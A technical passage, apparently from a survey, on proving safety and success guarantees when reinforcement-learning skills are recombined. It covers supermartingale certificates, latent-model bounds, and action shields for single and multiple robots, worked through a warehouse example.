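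Sampling error weakens the numbers further. In the earlier conference version of their paper, Neary and colleagues suggested using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sampled average, to get a confidence range. With 300 runs and a measured success rate of 0.99, it gives 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 0.92. Being 95% confident about five such skills at once requires a wider margin for each, which lowers the bound for the chain from 0.951 to about 0.60. An exact binomial calculation raises this to about 0.85, still below 0.95. Both figures apply only if the agent starts each skill from the same mix of states as in the tests.

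In the grid labyrinth, exact values could replace the estimates. When the policy is fixed, the slip probabilities are known, and the agent can observe its full state, a program can work backwards from the time limit and calculate the success probability from each of the 1,600 states. The lowest value over the entry states is a valid $p_c$. The physics version has too many states for this, so it needs a different kind of proof.

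The measured success rate of the whole system was close to the model's prediction throughout training. This suggests that success did not vary much across the entry states the agent reached in these labyrinths. A new order of skills could still bring the agent to entry states where success is less likely.

### Proving a success probability for one skill

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) proves a success probability from every entry state, for systems with continuous states and random disturbances. The method uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in an unfavourable game. If the gambler starts with one pound and can't go into debt, the chance of ever holding 100 pounds is at most 1 in 100, because any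 greater chance would push the expected amount above one pound.

For a skill, the quantity is a function *V* that assigns a number to each state. The skill has to reach its exit region without entering an unsafe region. *V* is a reach-avoid supermartingale if it meets four conditions, for some $\lambda > 1$ and $\varepsilon > 0$:

| States | Condition |
|---|---|
| All states | *V* is at least 0 |
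| Entry states | *V* is at most 1 |
| Unsafe states | *V* is at least λ |
| States outside the exit region where *V* is at most λ | The expected next value of *V* is at most *V* − ε |

By the gambler's argument, a run that starts in the entry condition has at most a 1/λ chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The last condition also stops the run from wandering for ever, since *V* cannot keep falling on average without going below zero. The skill therefore reaches its exit region safely with probability at least

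$$1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

This holds for runs of any length, with no time limit. It also holds separately for each entry state, as the product bound requires.

Take a robot on a ramp, with the exit two moves ahead and a drop five moves behind. Each move takes it forward with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2. Let *V* be 1 at the start and double with each move away from the exit, so that it is 32 at the drop. From any state in between, the expected next value is

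$$0.8 \times \frac{V}{2} + 0.2 \times 2V = 0.8\,V$$

*V* falls by a fifth on average, so all four conditions hold with λ = 32. The robot therefore reaches the exit safely with probability at least 0.969. The exact probability is 0.9991.

Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound from the same function. They show that any *V* satisfying the four conditions also shrinks on average by some factor γ < 1 at each step. If the system needs at least *N* steps to reach an unsafe state, the bound becomes

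$$1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}$$

On the ramp, γ is 0.8 and the robot needs at least five moves to reach the drop, so the bound rises to 0.990. This improvement matters more in a chain of ramps. For fifty in a row, the first bound guarantees a success probability of only 0.20 and the second guarantees 0.60, while the exact probability is 0.955.

### Learning the certificate and checking it

On the ramp, one can guess a suitable *V*. For a neural policy, Žikelić and colleagues learn *V* instead. They first train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, then adjust the policy and *V* together until *V* proves the required success probability. They use a binary search to find the highest probability they can prove this way. Their experiment allowed four hours for each skill.

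The conditions apply to infinitely many states, so checking a sample would not by itself prove that they hold. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the state space is bounded and that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state can cause only a proportionally small change in the next state. With a similar limit on the policy and *V*, a program can prove the conditions by testing a slightly stricter version at every point of a fine, finite grid, because *V* cannot change enough between neighbouring points to break the original conditions. Any points that fail show where *V* or the policy needs more training.

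A grid like this grows quickly with the number of state variables. A square three units wide has about 90,000 points at a spacing of 0.01. With six variables and 300 points for each, the grid would have more than 700 trillion points. The method also needs the equations of motion and the probability distribution of the disturbances, and the certificate covers only the system they describe.

### Certificates for a chain of rooms

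To combine certified skills, Žikelić and colleagues represent the task as a graph without loops. Each node is a region of the state space, and each edge is a skill that must take the agent from one region to the next while avoiding some unsafe region. Each skill's end region is the next skill's start region, so the inclusion checks hold by construction.

The program works through the nodes from start to finish. For each node, it multiplies each incoming edge's probability by the probability already certified for the node that edge comes from, and keeps the highest product. If a node's probability is below the one required for the whole task, the program doesn't train skills that start there.

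The test environment is a square divided into nine rooms, numbered by column and row from (0,0). The agent gets a small random push at every step. A single policy trained to go from the first room to the last sometimes hit a wall, and the program could not find a certificate for it. With separate skills, the program certified a route in three parts.

| Part of the route | Certified success probability |
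|---|---|
| (0,0) to (0,1) | 72.3% |
| (0,1) to (2,1) | 61.5% |
| (2,1) to (2,2) | 74.5% |
| Whole route | 33.0% |

A guarantee of 33% is far too low for a real robot, but it is a lower limit, and the true probability may be much higher. None of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plot for this route entered an unsafe area. To guarantee 95% for the whole route, each of the three skills would need a certificate of about 98.3%. Under the simpler bound, *V* would have to be about 59 times as high in the walls as in the entry region.

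Splitting a skill into shorter ones can lower the certified result. The program certified 57.7% for a single skill that crosses two rooms, from (0,0) to (2,0). For the same trip in two steps, it certified 75.1% and 71.4%, which multiply to 53.6%. But it could not certify the complete journey as one skill. The best division has as few skills as possible, with each still simple enough to certify.

### One function for every skill

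The product shrinks because each skill has its own function *V* and adds a new chance of failure when it starts. If one function works for all the skills, no multiplication is needed.

For safety alone, the function's expected value need not fall, as long as it never rises. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the conditions then reduce to those of a stochastic barrier function, an older kind of certificate, which bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state by 1/λ. If the same *V* meets these conditions under every skill in the library, its expected value doesn't rise whichever skill is running. The bound therefore holds however often the planner switches skills, provided that each choice depends only on what has already happened. With λ = 100, the probability of a violation is at most 0.01 for the whole run.

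This function is the probabilistic version of the shared invariant that allows safe switching at any moment, and it is just as hard to find. The three warehouse skills have no such function, because Recharge would still drive into the bay from the state where Fetch stops. A planner could avoid this by calling Recharge only when the robot is empty, but the certificate would then depend on the entry conditions again.

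### Skills known only through a simulator

Supermartingale certificates need equations for the dynamics, which engineers may not have. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that each part of the environment can be simulated. It models the environment as a known map of rooms, each with entrances, exits and bad states. Each exit has its own policy, which is meant to take the agent out by that exit without touching a bad state. The planner chooses an exit each time the agent enters a room.

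The planner has to remember which door the agent entered through, because a bad state may block the path to a given exit from one door but not from another. Delgrange and colleagues prove that an optimal planner needs no other memory.

To choose well, the planner needs each policy's probability of success. A large neural network is hard to analyse, so the method trains each policy together with a latent model, a small Markov decision process that imitates the room. An encoder assigns every real state to one of the model's states, and the policy chooses its action based only on that state. Training alternates between improving the policy and improving the model. A program can then calculate exactly how well the policy does in the latent model.

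Whether this result holds in the real room depends on the transition loss *L*. For each state and action, the real room and the model each have a probability distribution over the next latent state. *L* is the average distance between these two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they always agree.

The bound concerns a discounted value, which is $\gamma^i$ for a run that reaches its exit safely after *i* steps and 0 for a run that fails. These values multiply from room to room, just as probabilities do. They are never higher than the true success probability, so a lower bound on the value is also a lower bound on success, though it may be a poor one. With γ = 0.99, a skill that always succeeds in fifty steps has a value of only 0.605. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the values in the real room and in the latent model differ by at most

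$$\frac{L \times \text{average episode length}}{1-\gamma}$$

Since both values lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more carries no information. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of fifty steps on average, *L* must be below 0.0002 for the bound to be useful. Another version of the bound averages over all the states the agent visits and leaves out the episode length, but it still requires *L* to be below about 0.01.

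The method's estimate of *L* makes such small values hard to certify in a room with random events. The method runs the policy in the simulator, records the probability that the model gave to each transition that occurred, and subtracts the average from 1. If every action slips 10% of the time, leading to a different latent state, and the model predicts this exactly, it gives a probability of 0.9 to nine transitions in ten and 0.1 to the tenth, which averages 0.82. The estimated loss is then 0.18, although the true loss is zero. With γ = 0.99, even the bound without the episode length comes to about 18.

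More samples would not help, because the estimate is too high on average. A lower discount factor would tighten the bound, but it would also make the value less useful. With γ = 0.5, a skill that always succeeds in ten steps has a value of only about 0.001.

Delgrange and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds with moving obstacles, where standard deep reinforcement learning failed to find a policy that reached the target. They report that the observed values were close to those their model predicted. This is encouraging evidence for the latent models, but it doesn't tighten the worst-case bound.

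### New combinations and new entry states

None of the three methods requires retraining when the existing skills are good enough for a new task, but they differ in what someone has to check.

| Method | New training | New checking |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model | None, if existing skills meet their new targets | Solve the model for the new task, and confirm that the old estimates apply to the new entry states |
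| Supermartingales | None, if certified skills connect start to goal | Multiply the certified probabilities, and confirm that the regions, obstacles and dynamics are unchanged |
| Latent models | None, if the new map uses the same rooms | Compute a new planner, and compare the new entry states with those used for the estimates |

Neary and colleagues demonstrated this with four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. They trained three skills for the first labyrinth, using 150,000 steps. The second needed one new skill and reused two. By the fourth, every skill on the planned route already existed, and the program predicted that the system would meet the 95% requirement before the ball had moved in that labyrinth. The skills could be reused because each policy received the ball's position relative to the start of the current skill, so moving a room to another part of the labyrinth did not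 affect the policy.

A supermartingale certificate can sometimes also remain valid when the constraint changes. When an operator declares a new area off limits, the old certificate still holds if *V* is already at least λ throughout that area. Otherwise, the skill needs a new certificate and perhaps more training.

The main concern with sampled estimates is that the states where each skill starts may shift. In the model of Delgrange and colleagues, the agent's starting state in a room depends only on the door it comes through, so a planner can soundly use an average over the starting states for each door. How often the agent uses each door still depends on the planner, which doesn't exist yet when the policies are trained. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate these frequencies under a planner that chooses at random, and use the estimates to extend the guarantees to the final planner.

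A short calculation gives the cost of such a shift. Let $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the probability that a test started in state *s*, let $d_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the same probability under the new planner, and let $f(s)$ be the chance of failure from *s*. Then

$$\sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s)\, f(s) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\, f(s)$$

The new average failure probability is at most the old one multiplied by the largest ratio of the new distribution to the old. If testers used four doors equally often and the new planner always uses the same one, the ratio is four, and a measured failure probability of 0.01 could rise to as much as 0.04.

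For Recharge, the tests covered eight cells equally and the new sequence always starts in the yard, so the ratio is eight. The bound on Recharge's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.08, which equals the failure probability at the gate. If the tests had never included the yard, the ratio would be infinite and the old results would give no bound. An engineer who knows the new planner can calculate the ratio before the robot moves and run extra tests from the entry states where it is largest.

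## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks every action just before the robot carries it out, and blocks any action that could lead to a state from which the robot is no longer guaranteed to keep the constraint. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment, so unlike contracts, merged value functions and success probabilities, it requires no knowledge of each skill. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching such a component to a running system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents.

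### How to compute a shield

The calculation treats control as a game between the agent and its environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows, however unlikely. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Build the product of the model and the safety automaton.
2. Mark the violation state as dangerous.
3. Mark a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment has an outcome that leads to a dangerous state. Repeat until a full pass marks nothing new.
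4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

The unmarked states form the winning region *W*. If Post(*s*, *a*) is the set of possible next states after action *a* in state *s*, then

$$\text{Allowed}(s) = \{\,a : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W\,\}$$

Every state in *W* has at least one allowed action, because step 3 would otherwise have marked it. The running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

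On the warehouse map, step 3 marks nothing, because a robot carrying a drum next to the bay can always move elsewhere. The winning region is all fifteen ordinary product states, and the shield blocks only two moves: entering the bay from the depot while carrying a drum, and doing so from the charger.

Step 3 matters more when the robot cannot stop at once. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. In a small version of this problem, a robot drives towards a wall at up to three cells per time step. At each time step, it can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves the number of cells given by the resulting speed.

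| Pass | States marked as dangerous |
|---|---|
| Start | The robot has hit the wall |
| 1 | Speed 2 with no free cell ahead; speed 3 with at most one |
| 2 | Speed 3 with two free cells |
| 3 | None |

When the robot is moving at speed 2 with five free cells between it and the wall, the shield blocks it from accelerating, because that would leave it at speed 3 with two free cells. A rule that checked only one step ahead would have let it accelerate.

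### Why the guarantee covers any combination of skills

The shield allows only actions that keep the state in the winning region *W*, so *W* is an invariant, and the constraint holds by the same single-step induction as for a shared invariant. The argument does not depend on the policy, so it covers a single skill, a sequence of skills in any order, a merged value function, a skill that the planner interrupts halfway, and an untested skill.

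The three warehouse skills share no invariant on their own, but the shield creates one by blocking Recharge from moving into the bay with a drum. Engineers can then add a new skill without proving it safe, whereas the contract rule requires them to verify it and check it against the others.

In exchange, the guarantee depends entirely on four assumptions about the model and the shield:

- **Outcomes.** The model must include every outcome that can really happen. It can be much coarser than the real environment, and Alshiekh and colleagues allow a finite model of an environment with infinitely many states, provided that it errs on the side of caution.
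- **Start.** The run must begin in the winning region.
- **State.** The shield must know the current product state. In practice, an engineer writes a function that translates sensor readings into states of the model.
- **Control.** Every action must pass through the shield before it takes effect.

If the model leaves out people who walk through the corridor, the shield will not protect them. Some shields learn their model from new data as they run, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but their guarantees then depend on how accurate that model is.

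### Masking an action or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the skill chooses an action. Masking, also called pre-shielding, restricts the skill to a list of allowed actions. Replacement, or post-shielding, lets the skill choose any action and replaces a blocked action with an allowed one. The safety proof is the same for both, but the robot may behave differently under each.

How a shield blocks unsafe actions depends on what the skill outputs. A value function scores every action, so the robot can take the highest-scoring action that the shield allows. A network that outputs a single action needs a rule for replacing that action when it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests three replacements: a fixed safe action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest value. A fixed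 action is simple but may stop the task, while the highest-value safe action usually disturbs the skill least.

Replacement can also disrupt training. If the skill proposes one action and the shield carries out another, a naive learner credits the reward to the wrong action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting it to the action the robot took.

Skills learned behind a shield may come to depend on it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents with a shield outperformed agents without one during training. But when the learned policies were tested without a shield, those trained without one earned more reward and violated safety less often, because they had experienced the consequences of unsafe actions. An engineer who reuses a skill trained behind a shield should therefore keep the shield, and should not treat a lack of safety violations during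 training as evidence that the skill itself is safe.

### A robot that is safe and never charges

Suppose the loaded robot is at the depot and the planner calls Recharge. Recharge picks the bay, and the shield blocks that move. The robot then takes the next-best move by Recharge's scores, which do not depend on the load. The yard and C1 tie for next best because each is three moves from the charger through the bay.

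If the robot goes to C1, the charger is three moves back through the depot and the bay, or four moves ahead along the corridor, so Recharge sends the robot back. Moving to the depot is safe, so the shield allows it. At the depot the same thing happens, and the robot goes back and forth between the depot and C1 until its battery is flat. If the tie had been broken in favor of the yard, the robot would have gone back and forth between the depot and the yard.

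The shield keeps the drum out of the bay, as intended. The failure comes from combining it with Recharge, whose scores are still based on the route through the bay being open. The shield corrects one move at a time and doesn't update those scores to reflect that the whole route is closed. A policy trained with the shield in place would learn to take the corridor, but zero-shot recombination rules out that training. A planner with access to the map could find the corridor without any training, by searching for the shortest path that uses only allowed moves.

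A shield can also restrict the choice of skill instead of each action. It lets the planner call a skill only if the skill will satisfy the constraint throughout its run and end in the winning region. For a loaded robot at the depot, this rules out Recharge and leaves Drop. The robot takes its drum to the yard and then runs Recharge as trained. There is no loop, because the shield does not interfere with a skill once it has started.

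| | Shielding each action | Shielding the choice of skill |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers must know about the skills | Nothing | Where each one goes and where it stops |
| Effect on a running skill | May push it into unfamiliar states | None |
| Loaded robot at the depot | Loops between D and C1 | Runs Drop, then Recharge |
| If a skill misbehaves | The constraint still holds | The constraint may fail |

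A shield on the choice of skill again requires verifying each skill, because it relies on the same facts as a contract. Ascari and colleagues' option shielding relies on estimates instead, so it is only as reliable as those estimates. Shields on skill choice and shields on actions work well together. The planner can use what is known about the skills to avoid unsafe skill calls, and the action shield can enforce the constraint if that knowledge is wrong.

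Another remedy is to add a deadline to the constraint, so that failing to charge in time becomes a safety violation. Suppose the robot must keep its drum and reach the charger within thirty moves. The shield lets the robot loop as before until its thirteenth visit to C1, when five moves remain. Going back to the depot would leave four, and a loaded robot needs five from there, so the shield blocks the move and the robot has to go on to C2. From there the corridor is the shortest route, and Recharge completes the trip by itself. The robot meets the deadline but charges on move 29 instead of move 5, because a shield intervenes only when no later correction would be enough.

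### Keeping the goal within reach, and reaching it

Two papers from 2025 deal directly with liveness. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that blocks any action after which a goal might become unreachable. Engineers write the specification in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic in which they list assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. Both lists may include goals that must come true again and again. Computing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for full linear temporal logic.

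If the warehouse yard had a one-way gate into a fenced area with no charger, an ordinary safety shield would let the robot drive through, but a GR(1) shield with the goal "charge again and again" would stop the robot from entering.

However, the shield would not stop the robot from looping between D and C1. The corridor is open from both cells, so charging remains possible at every step. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that their shield keeps liveness achievable but does not enforce it.

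Computing the shield can also reveal an assumption that the engineers had not written down. In one test case, a mine pump must not run when methane is present. Georgescu and colleagues added the goal that high water must always clear eventually, but the synthesis tool showed that no controller could guarantee this, because methane might stay forever. They had to assume that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row, again and again. A loaded warehouse robot would need a similar assumption if other people could close a door in the corridor.

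The method in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does enforce liveness. It starts from a strategy template, which compactly describes infinitely many successful strategies through local requirements. For the warehouse, one requirement could be that a loaded robot that keeps returning to C1 must keep trying to move to C2. The method needs the graph of possible moves but not their probabilities.

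While the robot runs, the shield mixes the skill's action probabilities with a preference for the moves that the template requires. An operator can adjust the strength of this preference at any time, for example by raising it when the battery is low. If the mixture gives the move from C1 to C2 a probability of 0.1 on each visit, then on average the robot turns back nine times and needs 23 moves to reach the charger. If the probability is 0.5, it needs seven moves on average.

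A weak preference changes the original skill less. Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy's expected reward can come arbitrarily close to the best reward possible without a shield, if the robot can get from any state in the winning region to any other. They tested the method on a simulated robot in a grid, where users could add walls and new goals during a run. Their guarantee is about what happens eventually, so it doesn't limit how long a particular robot will take to charge.

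### Small risks that add up

An absolute shield blocks any action that could lead to a safety violation, however unlikely. Suppose each move from D to C1 has a 0.02 probability of slipping into the bay. For a loaded robot, an absolute shield blocks this move and leaves only the yard. If most actions carry some tiny risk, the shield may leave the robot almost nothing to do.

Probabilistic shields allow a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

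$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_{\min}(s')$$

$V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from *s'*. In their example, the shield blocks actions with a risk above 0.05 over the next fifteen steps. If every action in a state exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least risky one.

For a loaded robot at the depot, moving to C1 has a risk of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. This is below the limit, so the shield allows it every time. But the looping robot makes this move again and again. In fifteen steps it makes the move eight times, with a total violation probability of about 0.15, three times the limit. After 35 repetitions the probability is

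$$1 - 0.98^{35} \approx 0.51$$

The calculation assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible after each move, but the robot does not. Limiting the risk of each action to 0.05 therefore does not limit the risk of the whole run to 0.05.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents whether a shield has memory as a design choice. In its example, an agent makes four decisions, and each time it can take a safe action or one with a 0.1 probability of failure. The limit for the whole run is 0.1, so the agent may take the risky action once. A shield without memory allows it every time, because one risky action followed by safe ones is always within the limit. An agent that takes it four times fails with probability of about 0.34. To enforce the limit over the whole run, the shield has to keep track of the agent's earlier actions.

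### A risk budget for the whole run

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields with such a memory in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. An absolute shield enforces its constraint on every policy and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. The paper first proves that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, some environments allow no shield with both properties.

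In their counterexample, a robot receives one of two jobs, each with probability 0.5, and each job has a shortcut that always breaks the constraint. The probability of breaking the constraint may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the jobs stays within this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always breaks the constraint. Whether a robot with job 1 may take its shortcut therefore depends on what it would have done with job 2, which the shield cannot observe.

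Heck and colleagues therefore define several shields that give up part of one property. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(\text{risk}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to step *k*. Once the next action would take the total over the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions. With a limit of 0.05, this is what happens to the loaded robot at the depot:

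| Attempt to move from D to C1 | Total risk if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.020 | Allow |
| Second | 0.040 | Allow |
| Third | 0.059 | Block, and send the robot to the yard |

The violation probability for the whole run is about 0.04, which is within the limit, but the robot never charges. After the third attempt, it moves between the depot and the yard forever, with no further risk of a violation.

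The optimistic shield works here because all the risk lies along one path. In the example with two jobs, it would allow either shortcut, since each uses up exactly the budget of 0.5. A robot that takes both would always break the constraint. The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent behaves as badly as possible on the paths it did not follow. This guarantees the limit for every policy, but in the experiments the shield was about as restrictive as an absolute one.

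Heck and colleagues' main proposal, the saturated shield, lies between the two. It guarantees the limit, and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. There can be many such shields. One allows the shortcut in job 1 and blocks it in job 2, while another does the reverse.

The method approximates a saturated shield from recorded runs. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the records and considers each choice together with the history that led to it. It adds the choice to the shield if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. For the looping robot, it would add the first two moves to C1 and reject the third. A version without memory would have to either always allow the move or always block it. It would block it, because otherwise the robot could repeat the move until it slipped.

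An online version updates the shield with choices from the agent's own runs, but only between episodes, because updating during an episode would be unsafe. In the example with two jobs, a mid-episode update would immediately permit that shortcut for a robot with either job, which amounts to allowing both.

The experiments used four models with 15 to 87,000 states. The table shows three of the results for agents trained to collect reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the violation probability, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

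| Model | Limit | No shield | Absolute shield | Per-action shield | Shield built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 797 states | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, about 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone, 87,000 states | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The per-action shield did nothing useful in the first two cases. In the third, it met the limit and allowed more actions than the shield with a guarantee, but nobody could have predicted this from its threshold. Computing the minimum risks took less than a second for every model. Even on the largest model, the online shield handled about 900 decisions per second in simulation, compared with 2,200 for the absolute shield.

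When an agent uses its skills in a new order, it produces histories that are not in the shield's memory. The shield allows only the safest actions for those histories, so it stays safe but may block much of a new task until it has collected runs of that task. In most of the tests, the shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

### When two shields leave no common action

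An operator can add a constraint to a robot that already has a shield by computing a second shield and allowing only the actions that both shields allow. This can leave the robot with no action at all, even if each shield is correct.

A loaded robot at the depot has four moves left to reach the charger. Shield 1 keeps drums out of the bay, and shield 2 enforces the deadline whether or not the robot is carrying a drum. The robot can put the drum down in the yard without using an extra move.

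| State | Shield 1 allows | Shield 2 allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, four moves left | Y, C1 | B, Y, C1 | Y, C1 |
| C1, three moves left | D, C2 | D | D |
| D, two moves left | Y, C1 | B | Nothing |

The robot can reach a state where no action is allowed by both shields, even though the shields don't seem to conflict at the start. If it chooses C1, the only action both shields allow there leads to such a state. Shield 2 allows C1 because it assumes the robot can take the route through the bay, which shield 1 will block.

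The sound method is to build the product of the map with both automata and compute one shield from it. That shield marks C1 with three moves left as dangerous, and at the start it allows the robot to go only to the yard. The robot can then leave its drum there and reach the charger in time. The drawback is that the product can be very large, because the numbers of automaton states multiply. Ten constraints with three automaton states each can multiply the size of the map by 59,049.

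Sometimes even the joint shield has no solution. In Georgescu and colleagues' mine example, one rule requires the pump to run after high water and another requires it to stay off after methane. The designers assumed that high water and methane would never occur together. A shield that enforced both rules succeeded in every training run but failed in every test run, because the tests included both conditions at once. No action could then satisfy both rules, so the shield let the agent's own choice through.

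The paper's own method detected the broken assumption and changed the first rule, so that the requirement to run the pump applies only when there is no methane. It then kept the revised rules in every test run. This is a reasonable outcome for a mine, but it is a different guarantee from the one the operators started with. When two constraints conflict, it is better for someone to decide before deployment which one gives way than to leave that decision to the replacement rule.

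### When the robot cannot tell which state it is in

A similar conflict arises when the shield can't observe the full state. Without a load sensor, the robot may be unable to distinguish (D, empty) from (D, carrying). A shield can track every state the robot might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. At the depot, this blocks the bay whether or not the robot is carrying a load, so even an empty robot has to take the long route.

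In other places, the possible states may have no safe action in common. Suppose a robot is next to a staircase but does not know which side the staircase is on. If only a left turn is safe in one case and only a right turn in the other, no action is sure to be safe. The shield has to keep the robot from getting into that position, so the algorithm must run on sets of possible states instead of single states. The warehouse's fifteen ordinary product states form 32,767 non-empty sets, although many may never occur.

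In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), only the agents with a shield always satisfied the specification, and they also learned faster. When the researchers phased the shield out during training, the agents performed about as well as they had with it, but the formal guarantee ends when the shield is off.

### Several robots with separate shields

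When several robots share a space, a central shield can check their combined actions, but its model has to cover every combination of their states. A single warehouse robot has sixteen possible states, one for each combination of cell and load, so ten robots have about 1.1 trillion joint states. The shield also has to communicate with every robot at every step.

Giving each robot its own shield avoids the communication, but it can make the robots too cautious. Suppose one empty robot waits at the depot and another at the charger, and the bay has room for only one, so the only unsafe combination is both entering at once. Neither shield has information about the other robot's next action, so each has to keep its own robot out. Neither robot uses the bay, although one could enter safely if the other waited.

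*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, compares three ways to divide a joint shield among the agents. Melcer and colleagues start from one safe combination of actions and add actions for each agent as long as every combination remains safe. This method is sound, but it loses any behaviour that requires coordination. Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in order and let each one rely on the guarantees of those before it. Adalat and colleagues let the agents rely on each other's guarantees in a circle.

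In their method, a contract is a list of promises, one for each agent, that together imply the shared constraint. In the warehouse, the robot at the charger could promise to stay out of the bay whenever the other robot is at the depot. To check a contract, a program builds the product of the environment with an automaton for each promise. It then removes states much as it would for a single shield, but the condition for keeping a state is stricter. Each agent must have a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of one action from each list leads to another kept state.

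This condition makes the circular reasoning sound. Once the program has found the lists, each agent can choose from its own list without knowing what the others choose, and all the promises hold. The proof is again by induction on steps, and it also covers new skills because any choice from the lists is safe. However, each agent must be able to work out its current list from what it observes.

In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to the goal. Until somebody reaches the goal, a runner that has gone through a door must always have a way back. Without a contract, the runner's shield must assume the others might walk away, so it keeps the runner out of every doorway. If a contract commits the others to staying on their plates, the shield can let the runner through.

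In three of the six environments, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen constraint without a contract. The program found at least one valid contract for each of these environments.

| Environment | Contracts checked | Contracts that passed | Separate shields possible without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Routing paths on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | No |
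| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Collecting food together | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Doors and pressure plates | 2 | 1 | No |
| Warehouse queue | 1,369 | 16 | No |

These problems are small, with only two or three controlled agents each. Each training run took between half an hour and just over an hour, about the same as with ordinary separate shields, but this excludes the time spent finding and checking the contracts. The results show that contracts can recover useful behaviour, but not how well the search for contracts would work for a fleet of robots.

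The guarantee also depends on every agent following its own list. If a door holder has a faulty shield and leaves its plate, the runner can be trapped behind a closed door even though its own shield works correctly.

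## How a certificate depends on its model of the setting

Every guarantee so far relies on a model, such as a map of the warehouse, a list of possible moves, or the equations of motion of a racing car. When the robot moves to a new setting, some parts of its certificate stay valid and others need a new check.

| Change | Warehouse example | Still valid | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order of skills | Recharge straight after Drop | Each skill's contract, and the shield | The inclusion check for each new pair, and success rates estimated from other entry states |
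| New task, same constraint | Fetch two drums before charging | Contracts and the shield | Any new order of skills, and any newly merged policy |
| New task, new constraint | Keep drums out of the corridor too | The model of the robot's movements | The safety automaton, the contracts and the shield |
| New layout | A door between C2 and the bay | The constraint and its automaton | The map, the shield, and the contract of any skill that can reach the change |
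| New dynamics | A wet floor | The constraint and its automaton | Every contract, success probability and shield that relies on the old movements |
| New sensor conditions | Dim lighting | Proofs about the model itself | The labelling function, and the contract of any skill that steers by those sensors |

An operator usually knows about a new task before the robot starts. But a floor can get wet or a lamp can fail during a run, and the certificate may then stop applying without anyone noticing.

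A proof that covers every possible run fails only if the new setting adds an outcome that the model left out. Suppose builders put a door between C2 and the bay. In the old model, a robot that drives north from C2 hits a wall and stays where it is, so the old shield allows the move even when the robot has a drum. With the door there, the same move takes the drum into the bay. If an outcome is removed instead, for example because new tyres stop the robot from slipping sideways, the old shield is still safe, although it may block moves that no longer carry any risk. A bound on probabilities can fail even when an outcome is removed, because others become more likely.

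### Why samples alone cannot certify an unbounded run

If nobody knows the probabilities in a new setting, engineers can try to measure them. Suppose a loaded robot waits at the depot until the yard is clear, on a floor that may slope slightly towards the bay. In one version of the warehouse the robot never rolls, and in the other it rolls into the bay with a probability of one in a million at each step. Engineers test 10,000 steps of waiting.

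| | Never rolls | Rolls once in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tests show no roll | 1 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a violation within 500 steps | 0 | 0.0005 |
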